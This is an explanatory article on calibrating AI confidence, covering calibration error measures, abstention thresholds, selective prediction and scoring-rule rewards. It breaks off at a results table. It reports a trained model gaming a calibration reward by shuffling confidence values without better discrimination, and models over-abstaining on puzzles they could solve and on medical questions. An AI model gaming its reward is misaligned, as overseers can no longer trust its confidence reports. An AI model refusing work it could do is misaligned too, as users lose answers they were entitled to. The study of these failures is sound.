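# Should AI systems be calibrated only where they claim high confidence?

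## What calibration measures, and why some errors cost more than others

A language model can state its confidence in an answer, which is the probability it gives that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The idea comes from the study of forecasts, and it matters for AI systems because people act on their answers without checking each one.

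An AI system overclaims when it states more confidence than its chance of being correct warrants, and underclaims when it states less or declines to answer a question it would probably have got right. The two mistakes seldom do equal harm. Researchers disagree about whether confidence has to be accurate at every level or only where a system claims to be nearly sure.

### Measuring the gap

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which the forecast was 60%, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Formally, a predictor *p* is calibrated if E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v* for every value *v* that it gives, where *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. Calibration is a property of collections of cases, never of a single case. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that two calibrated forecasters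 can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. This is possible because each number describes a different collection of days.

Testing calibration requires many answers, and the results are usually shown in a reliability diagram. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes how to make one. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, for instance ten bins of equal width, then plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overclaiming, and points above it show underclaiming. The same system can do both at different levels of confidence. The number of bins is a matter of judgment, because a few wide bins hide detail and many narrow ones leave some empty.

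Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ᵦ is the number in bin *b*, and the sum runs over the bins. The result is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by bin size. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so a bin with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy adds as much as a bin of the same size with 80% confidence and 90% accuracy.

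Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore reported average confidence minus average accuracy alongside ECE. Across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, so the models were overconfident overall. But errors in opposite directions cancel in this figure, and the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When they guessed a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On science trivia and school reading tests, nearly all of them were more accurate than their stated confidence implied.

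What is needed is a measure that keeps the two directions apart. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, proved that calibration error splits exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part. Applied to the bins above, the split is:

overclaiming part = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × max(confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ, 0)

underclaiming part = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × max(accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ, 0)

Every bin contributes to one part or to neither, so the two parts add up to ECE. This split differs from the original, in which Berta and colleagues consider a choice between two classes and measure confidence in whichever class the model favours, so a probability of 0.2 for one class counts as 0.8 for the other. That flip would mislead when the number is a system's confidence in its own answer, because 0.2 on answers that are right half the time is underclaiming. In a simulation where a model overclaimed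 on some predictions and underclaimed on others, their method split the error into two equal parts, while plain ECE would have reported only the total.

Recent models can be overconfident or underconfident, and the size of the error depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated at spotting AI-generated portraits, with average confidence 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). On a question-answering test for AI agents in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), its stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave the Ultra version of the model 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average stated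 chance of settling one was 61.7%, and it settled 10.3%. Underconfidence is rarer in these reports, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice items. A calibration score therefore describes a model on a particular set of questions, and applying it to other questions is risky.

### Calibrated and uninformative

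Suppose a system answers 74% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 74%. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust, because right and wrong answers get the same number. Valdenegro-Toro lists this among the ways to cheat at calibration.

The system that always states 74% lacks discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This system scores 0.5 because all its answers tie.

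This has happened in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. The score rewarded correct answers and penalised the squared gap between confidence and result. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few frequently used confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

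The opposite combination also occurs. On the open conjectures, every confidence band lay on the overclaiming side, so the whole ECE of 0.513 was overclaiming. Yet AUROC was 0.714. Of the 17 problems to which the model gave 75% or more, it solved four; of the other 70 it solved five. A mathematician deciding where to spend a month could make good use of that ranking and would be foolish to believe the percentages. (The model had picked only problems that it rated at 50% or better, so the result is silent about its low-confidence claims.)

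Training can improve both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on worked examples and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its outputs. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning on the same data lowered ECE only to 0.135 and barely changed AUROC, which was 0.809. The researchers attributed that drop in ECE to better accuracy, not to better judgment about which answers were wrong.

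A high AUROC can also mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated a confidence estimate that reflected how hard each question was but ignored the answer. It had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. An estimate can therefore score well on both measures without helping to choose between two answers to the same question.

### A drug dose and a list of names

None of these measures accounts for what happens after someone reads the answer. Valdenegro-Toro calls overconfidence the worst case because it gives a false sense of security, and calls underconfidence misleading but less dangerous. That ranking is right for many uses, but not for all of them.

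Suppose a nurse asks an AI system for a child's dose of a drug. If the system hedges, she looks the dose up or rings the pharmacist, which takes a few minutes. If it is confident and wrong, the child may get ten times the right dose. If a wrong dose is a thousand times as bad as the delay from checking, she should rely on the answer only when the chance of error is at most one in a thousand. When the system states 99.9% confidence but is right only 95% of the time, she skips the check and gives fifty wrong doses in a thousand, where she expected one. She would check an answer given with 60% confidence anyway, so it makes no difference to her if the true figure is 50%. The size of the calibration error matters less to her than whether it leads her to skip a check she needed.

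Underclaiming is the worse mistake when, for example, someone wants forty possible names for a bakery and a name counts as correct if she likes it. She can read and reject a bad name in two seconds, however confident the system claimed to be in it. But a system that withheld every name it was unsure of might give her only three and leave out the one she would have chosen.

Caution has a drawback even with drug doses. If the system hedges on every dose, it causes no overdoses, but the nurse calls the pharmacist every time and would do as well without it.

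### A thousand questions

In this example, a system answers 1,000 questions. Its answer has a 0.95 chance of being correct on 400 of them, 0.8 on 300, 0.5 on 200, and 0.2 on the last 100, so the expected number of correct answers is 380 + 240 + 100 + 20 = 740. The answers stay the same throughout, and only the confidence attached to them varies.

An accurate system would state the true chance for each group. An uninformative one would state 0.74 every time, and a boastful one would state 1.0 every time. A cautious one would state 0.5 for the first two groups and 0.2 for the other two. The expected scores below use one bin for each confidence value that a system states.

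| Stated confidence | Overclaiming part | Underclaiming part | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Uninformative: 0.74 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Boastful: 1.0 throughout | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cautious: 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

The cautious system states 0.5 on 700 questions and gets 620 of them right, or 0.886. It states 0.2 on the other 300 and gets 120 right, or 0.4. The gaps are 0.386 and 0.2, and their weighted average is 0.7 × 0.386 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.33, all of it underclaiming. The system shows no overclaiming because its stated confidence never exceeds the true chance in any of the four groups, and in the last group the two are equal. The uninformative system also shows none, but only because it overclaims on the 300 hardest questions and underclaims on the other 700, and these errors cancel in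 the one bin they share.

The system's AUROC of 0.77 shows that it separates easier questions from harder ones fairly well. Someone with a record of its results could learn to read its 0.5 as 0.89 and its 0.2 as 0.4, and would then have calibrated numbers. But no such translation can recover the difference between the 0.95 group and the 0.8 group, because the system gives both the same number. That difference, between one wrong answer in twenty and one in five, would matter to the nurse and to anyone else who has to decide which answers to check first.

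Whether this counts against the cautious system depends on the target. If the target penalises only overclaiming, the system gets full marks, but so would one that stated zero confidence in every answer. The cautious system also trivially meets a requirement that claims of 90% or more be reliable, because it makes none. ECE does penalise it, but ranks it below the boastful system, which is certain of all 260 of its wrong answers. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it would not change if the system halved every number it stated. Is the cautious system acceptable? If not, what target would rule it out while still treating a confident error as worse than a hedge?

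## The view that only confident claims need to be reliable

The cautious system in the example above never states more than 50% confidence, so anyone who acts only on claims of 90% or more will never act on a wrong answer from it. On one view, that is all the reliability a system needs. Its high-confidence answers have to be right, but somebody will check the others, so the exact confidence it states for them makes no difference.

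### Trusted or checked

The argument for this view is that an AI system's stated confidence matters only when it changes what people do. A nurse given a dose by the system can either administer it or check it first. She would check a dose the system was 60% sure of even if such claims were correct exactly 60% of the time, so a month of engineering work to achieve that would change nothing on her ward. The same month spent on claims above 99.9%, which she might act on without checking, might prevent an overdose.

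Some systems already work this way. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrail models as routers. A guardrail labels a request or response safe or unsafe and, depending on its confidence, blocks it, lets it through or defers it to a reviewer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. Reinforcement learning raised the macro F1 score of Qwen3-4B's decisions on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, and the model solved as many problems as before. A question that the small model declines still gets an answer, though this takes one call to a larger model.

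Where errors do serious harm, people may prefer a system whose confident claims are reliable, even if it answers less often. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *TruthRL* that a model that gives fewer correct answers but reliably abstains when unsure is far more trustworthy than a more accurate model that often makes things up.

### Where to put the bar

C. K. Chow set out the rule for placing the bar in 1970, in work on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost *E* and an abstention cost *A*. If the system's answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average and abstaining costs *A*. Answering is the cheaper choice when

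(1 − *p*)*E* < *A*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *A*/*E*.

The bar depends only on the ratio of *A* to *E*. For the nurse, an error is a thousand times as bad as a check, so the bar is 1 − 1/1000, or 99.9%. For the bakery names, *A* is larger than *E*, so the bar is below zero and the system should offer every name it has.

Researchers who train language models usually write the same rule as a score. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses *L* points, which is the error penalty. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining gives up 1 point and an error gives up 1 + *L*. The ratio *A*/*E* is then 1/(1 + *L*), and the threshold is

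*t* = 1 − 1/(1 + *L*) = *L*/(1 + *L*).

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold *t* at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) derives the same threshold. It adds that if the system knows its chance of being right and follows the rule exactly, its accuracy on the questions it answers is at least *t*, because that accuracy is an average of chances that all exceed *t*.

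Chow's rule gives the view its formal backing, because the rule requires only that the confidence estimate fall on the correct side of the threshold *t*. Suppose a system states 0.1 confidence in an answer that has a 0.5 chance of being correct. If *t* is 0.75, the system abstains, as it should, and the large error in its confidence does no harm.

### Coverage and selective risk

The study of systems that may decline to answer goes by the name of selective prediction. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, give the standard definitions, which draw on work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010 and by Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017. Let *g*ᵢ be 1 if the system's confidence on question *i* reaches the bar and 0 if it does not, and let *e*ᵢ be 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over *N* questions,

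coverage = Σ *g*ᵢ / *N*

selective risk = Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *g*ᵢ.

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and normally raises risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold, and researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve.

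The thousand questions from the previous section show how the curve works. The accurate system can distinguish its four groups, so it can answer only the safest group or add the others one at a time. The last column gives the error penalties for which each choice earns the highest expected score.

| Groups answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld | Best when *L* is |
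|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 20 | 5% | 360 | 4 to 19 |
| 0.95 and 0.8 | 70% | 80 | 11.4% | 120 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 | 90% | 180 | 20% | 20 | 0.25 to 1 |
| All four | 100% | 260 | 26% | 0 | below 0.25 |

Answering 70% of the questions instead of 40% adds 240 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. If each correct answer earns one point, this raises the total score only when the penalty for an error is less than four points. Above a penalty of 19 points, answering any group of questions lowers the score, so the best policy is to answer none.

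Selective risk is an average, so it can meet a target even when some answers are unreliable. At 90% coverage the system is right on 80% of the questions it answers, but 200 of those answers have only a 50% chance of being correct, and the easy questions bring the average up. This satisfies a promise that at least 80% of answers will be correct. Promising that each answer has at least a 0.8 chance of being correct would rule out those 200 answers and limit coverage to 70%. The nurse needs this stronger promise because she is dealing with one child. Anyone who asks for reliable commitments has to say which promise they mean.

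The curve depends only on how a system ranks its answers. The cautious system correctly ranks its first two groups above the rest but gives both the same confidence, so its curve has points at 70% and 100% coverage and none at 40%. No confidence threshold lowers its risk to 5%. The uninformative and boastful systems give every answer the same confidence, so each can answer either everything or nothing. If one of them declined questions at random, its expected risk would stay at 26%.

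### Asking a model to check its own answer

A system can easily get its ranking from the model itself. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with five small open models. Phalod computed the probability each model assigned to the wording of each option, averaged over the words to avoid penalizing long options, and took the most probable option as the answer. Its probability relative to the other options was the baseline confidence. Phalod then showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability the model gave to "True" as the new confidence.

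Self-checking helped Qwen2.5-7B a lot on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. When Phalod allowed 10% of answers to be wrong, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions with the baseline and 46.3% with the self-check. The model gained far less on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

| Confidence signal (Qwen2.5-7B) | ARC: coverage at 10% error | ARC: error at 80% coverage | TruthfulQA: coverage at 10% error | TruthfulQA: error at 80% coverage |
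|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 0.9% | 36.9% | 0.4% | 44.4% |
| Self-check | 46.3% | 27.1% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| Total probability | 33.4% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 37.5% |

Much of the jump from 0.9% to 46.3% reflects a weak baseline. The last row shows the results when Phalod left out the averaging and used the total probability of each option, which requires no second question. That alone raised coverage on ARC-Challenge to 33.4%, and it beat the self-check on TruthfulQA by both measures. Leaving out the averaging also changes which option the model picks, so some of the improvement may come from better answers rather than better confidence estimates.

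Results for the other models were mixed. When an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 checked its own answers, it ranked them slightly worse than chance on both tests. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false, though the experiment cannot rule out other differences between the tests as the explanation. If the suggestion is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants to make only the confident claims reliable, since confident errors are likely to come from a model's own misconceptions.

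One result does favour the view. In some settings, the self-check ranked answers better than the baseline did, although its probabilities were less well calibrated. A team that only needs to decide which answers to release could use the ranking and ignore the probabilities.

### Training with a fixed penalty

Researchers can build a confidence threshold into training instead of adding one afterwards. Wei and colleagues did so with a simple reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This sets the threshold at 0.5, because answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

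Their training method has the model write several responses to each question, then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one response is wrong and another is "I don't know". If every response that isn't correct scores −1, the two tie and the model learns nothing from the pair. If abstaining scores 0, the abstention is above the average and becomes more likely. But in a group where most responses are correct, an abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely.

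Wei and colleagues trained the model Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved documents, using a three-way reward that scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently. The model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly before training. Afterwards it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 24.0%. A version trained with no separate reward for abstaining answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% wrongly, and hardly ever abstained. The three-way reward therefore led to 3.7 fewer correct answers per hundred questions but about 20 fewer wrong ones, which is a better result for almost any use.

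Wei and colleagues also tried adding half a point for each abstention and, in another run, taking half a point away. The half-point bonus raises the threshold to 0.75, the same as an error penalty of 3. It cut wrong answers to 15.8% but raised abstentions to 33.7%. They concluded that the neutral reward was best, because correct answers minus wrong ones came to 37.2 per hundred questions, against 34.7 with the bonus. But that score uses an error penalty of 1, the same penalty the neutral reward trains for. With an error penalty of 3, the order reverses: the model trained with the bonus scores 3.1 points per hundred questions and the neutral one scores -1.6. The experiment shows that a model does best at or near the penalty it trained with, but not what that penalty ought to be.

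*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) presents a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each value of the penalty, *L*. On logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, a small model trained with no penalty was right on 84% of the puzzles it answered. That rose to 95% with a penalty of 1 and to over 99% with a penalty of 10. The model trained with a penalty of 20 stopped answering altogether.

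The drawback is clearer in the results on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Each row gives the results for a separately trained copy of Qwen3.5-4B.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
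| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the wrong answers and lost less than one correct answer per hundred. The last increase, from 5 to 10, avoided 2.5 wrong answers per hundred but lost 19 correct ones, or nearly eight for each error avoided. That trade is worth making if an error is as bad as losing ten correct answers, but not if it is only as bad as losing five.

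Mohamadi and colleagues found that the model with no penalty correctly answered 75.2% of the 878 MATH problems that the most cautious model mostly declined. That is below the 91% threshold that a penalty of 10 implies, so on average the cautious model was following Chow's rule. Some refusals in the logic experiment are harder to defend. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 10 declined one puzzle in 71.9% of its attempts, although it was right every time it answered and the puzzle model with no penalty solved that puzzle every time.

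The same method made the model abstain on nearly all medical exam questions. Qwen3-1.7B got about half of the questions right in MedMCQA, a multiple-choice medical test, when it answered all of them. A penalty of 5 raised its accuracy to 87.0% on the questions it answered, but it answered only 7.3% of them. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6%. Abstaining that often may well be the correct policy given the model's limited medical knowledge. The penalty of 10 set a bar of 91% accuracy, and none of the medical models reached it even on the questions they answered.

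One result directly supports this view against its main rival, the demand for accuracy at every confidence level. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another copy of the MATH model to state its confidence, with a reward for calibration, and let it answer only when its confidence reached *t*. If its confidence were perfectly accurate, it would make the same decisions as the model trained on the penalty to answer or abstain. But with a penalty of 10, it got 42.7% of the problems right and 2.6% wrong, while the answer-or-abstain model got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues explain the gap by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem on the way to a narrower one. A model that must state accurate confidence everywhere has less capacity left for accuracy near *t*.

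The comparison was slightly uneven because it set five models, each trained for one penalty, against a single confidence model used for all five. With a penalty of 1, the advantage shrank to 1.5 points per hundred questions, and with no penalty the confidence model was slightly ahead. At least on this evidence from one small model, the case for training only the decision is strong where errors are penalized very heavily and weak elsewhere.

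### Charging more for overconfidence

A gentler version of the view keeps the confidence figure and penalises errors in one direction more heavily. Pham and colleagues trained a small guardrail model with a loss of this kind. They presented the same safety case in several formats, such as a user's request, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. For each item, let *c* be the guardrail's confidence in its label and *r* the average probability it gave to the correct label when the same case appeared in other formats. The calibration part of the loss is the average of

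0.2 × max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)².

The first term applies when the guardrail is overconfident and the second when it is underconfident. Gaps of less than 0.05 add nothing. A confidence of 0.9 where *r* is 0.7 adds 0.0045, while underclaiming by the same amount adds half as much, 0.00225. Pham and colleagues justify the weighting on the grounds that nobody reviews an overconfident decision, whereas a reviewer can deal with an underconfident one.

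On three benchmarks with formats or policies absent from the guardrail's training, expected calibration error was between 5.9 and 10.0 percentage points, compared with 25.4 to 38.1 without the calibration loss. This large improvement is weak evidence for penalizing overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence, because the comparison removed the whole calibration loss. A run with equal weights could have isolated the effect of the heavier penalty. Without one, the gain may come entirely from calibrating across formats.

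Pham and colleagues also tested the guardrail as a router. They set its confidence threshold on familiar data so that it would decide at least 80% of cases itself and defer the rest. On the new benchmarks, the version without the calibration loss decided only 34% to 42% of cases, while the version with it decided 73% to 78%. But the decisions made with the calibration loss were of lower quality, with an F1 of 75.0 on the benchmark of agent logs, compared with 87.5 without it. Because the two versions decided such different shares of cases, they may be at different points on similar risk-coverage curves. The results also show that a threshold set on familiar cases can lead a system to decide a very different share of new ones. Statistical guarantees try to address this problem.

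### What the view takes for granted

Every argument so far relies on someone being available to answer the questions that the system declines. At a bar of 0.9, the accurate system in the example declines 600 of its 1,000 questions, including 360 that it would have got right. This is slow but safe if a pharmacist can handle 600 calls. If she can handle only 100, the nurses will start to give doses without checking, and the reliability of the confident answers won't help them. Pham and colleagues themselves note that underconfident but correct decisions flood the review queue. Other people have no reviewer at all, such as someone who asks a chatbot about a dose because the pharmacy is closed. If the chatbot declines to answer, that person has a reason to wait but no other help.

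The view also assumes that one confidence threshold suits every user. He and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty represents a single preference about risk. The MATH results show how badly a mismatched penalty can serve a user. When errors carried no penalty, the model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.64 points per question and the model trained without a penalty scored 0.89. When ten points were deducted for each error, the first scored 0.39 and the second scored −0.20. Users can't correct the mismatch if the system only answers or abstains. Someone content with an 80% chance of being right can't recover the answers that a threshold of 0.9 withheld. Stating the penalty in the prompt would let each user choose, if models could learn to respond to it.

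Finally, something has to keep the system answering. Requiring only confident claims to be reliable doesn't do this, because a system that makes no claims meets the requirement. The rewards that Wei and Mohamadi and their colleagues used include a point for a correct answer, so not answering is the best policy only when no answer is likely enough to be right. Other designs need an outside mechanism, such as a coverage requirement or a second system that takes over.

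Mohamadi and colleagues tried the second remedy by arranging their models in a cascade. A question goes first to the model with the highest penalty and moves to the next whenever a model abstains. On MATH, this raised correct answers from 62.9% to 90.0% with an average of only 1.58 queries per question. But wrong answers also rose, from 2.8% to 10.0%, because the last model received only questions on which four others had abstained. Stopping one model earlier left 4.6% of the questions unanswered and kept wrong answers to 6.9%. A user who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether it came from the model that is right 95.8% of the time when it answers or from the last model, which never learned to abstain.

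## The view that confidence should be accurate at every level

A system trained for one error penalty suits only users who share that penalty. The rival view is that a system should attach an accurate probability to every answer and leave the decision to the user. Because the trainer cannot know which figure someone will act on, a claim of 60% has to be as trustworthy as one of 95%.

### One number for many users

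Suppose three users ask the same thousand questions and lose 0.5, 3 and 9 points, respectively, for each wrong answer. Chow's rule gives them confidence thresholds of 0.33, 0.75 and 0.9. The table compares each user's expected total score with a system that states accurate confidence and with systems that answer or abstain at one fixed threshold.

| System | User with *L* = 0.5 | User with *L* = 3 | User with *L* = 9 |
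|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence | 630 | 380 | 200 |
| Fixed bar of 0.33 | 630 | 180 | −900 |
| Fixed bar of 0.75 | 580 | 380 | −100 |
| Fixed bar of 0.9 | 370 | 320 | 200 |

Each fixed system matches the accurate system for its intended user but does worse for the other two. The accurate system, which isn't designed for a particular user, serves the first user well only because half of the answers it gives 0.5 confidence are correct. If it had stated 0.3 for those answers, the user would have discarded 200 answers that add 50 points to the total.

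Middle confidence values don't affect what the nurse does, because she checks everything below 99.9%. They do matter to a company that sells the same model to her hospital, a law firm and people naming bakeries, because these customers need different levels of confidence before they rely on an answer.

### What the middle values are for

On many questions, nobody can justify 90% confidence. Forecasts of elections or next month's sales usually carry moderate probabilities, and people still plan around them. If a system is reliable only above 90%, these people can't rely on the probabilities it gives them.

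Calibration at middle confidence levels also matters when someone combines several sources. Suppose five independent sources each give 70% to the same answer to a yes-or-no question that started at even odds. Multiplying the odds gives (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. If each source is really right only 55% of the time, the correct figure is 73%. Modest overconfidence in each source has produced unjustified near-certainty in the combined result, which is a good reason to doubt that high-confidence claims can be made reliable without calibrating the rest.

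Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer each question several times and weighted each vote by the confidence attached to it. If the model answers "Lyon" twice at 0.3 confidence and "Paris" once at 0.8, a plain majority vote picks Lyon, while the weighted vote picks Paris. Averaged over seven datasets, the weighted vote was more accurate than either a plain majority vote or the single most confident answer.

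Using confidence to decide which answers to check gives the view weaker support, because that decision depends mostly on how the answers rank by confidence. Xie and colleagues had a model look up documents only when its confidence was low. With 58% of the lookups, it got 95% of the accuracy gain available on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. This approach requires a good ranking and one well-chosen threshold, which need not be near the top of the confidence scale.

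### Scores that reward an honest number

Developers can use scoring rules to train a system to be accurate even at confidence levels that no particular user has asked for. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gets a lower expected score. The idea developed in weather forecasting, economics and psychology, and according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Savage made it a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. The 2007 journal version of Gneiting and Raftery's paper characterised proper rules in full generality.

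The best-known rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let *q* be the stated confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Written so that higher is better, the score is −(*q* − *y*)². If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

−[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*).

Multiplying out both sides confirms the equality. The last term does not depend on *q*, and the first term is zero when *q* = *p* and negative otherwise. So *p* is the single best report, which means the Brier score is strictly proper.

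Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the distance |*q* − *y*| and the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.3. A system trained with this penalty learns to claim certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

The logarithmic score is ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The slope of its expected value is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it, so this score is also strictly proper. The two rules penalize confident errors very differently.

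| Confidence stated in a wrong answer | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.999 | −0.998 | −6.91 |
| 1 | −1 | minus infinity |

The Brier score limits the penalty for any single error to one point, whereas the log score's penalty for a wrong answer stated with certainty is infinite, so no number of good answers can offset it.

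The nurse would care about the difference. Her system stated 99.9% for answers with a 95% chance of being right, which lowers its expected Brier score by 0.0024. Stating 0.7 for an answer with a chance of 0.5 lowers it by 0.04, about seventeen times as much. The log score reverses the order, with a loss of 0.148 for the first mistake and 0.087 for the second. Both rules reward honesty at every level, but they disagree about which dishonesty is worse. (Each amounts to a different mixture of thresholds, which is the next section's subject.)

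### Adding a Brier term to the reward

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of any confidence the model states. An answer with a chance *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p* whether the model states 10% or 99% confidence, so this reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

The model's internal probabilities also become less accurate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that a reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. The reward does not favour a spread of responses that reflects real doubt. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, though it still got more than half of them wrong.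 Xie and colleagues contrast this with learning from worked examples, which fits a model's probabilities to frequencies in the data.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model write out its reasoning, give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with it, and finally state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A checker marks the answer, and the reward is

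*y* − (*q* − *y*)².

The reward is therefore 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Training compares 32 responses to each question, much as in Wei and colleagues' method.

Suppose an answer has a 0.5 chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its reward is 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, an average of 0.09. If it states 0.5, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, an average of 0.25. Stating the true probability gives the highest average reward because the Brier score is proper and the added correctness term does not depend on the stated confidence *q*.

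The model still has an incentive to be right. With honest confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues proved that this works for any proper score with bounded penalties, provided the correctness term is large enough. The log score's penalties are unbounded, so a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence can sometimes get a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

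The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
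|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
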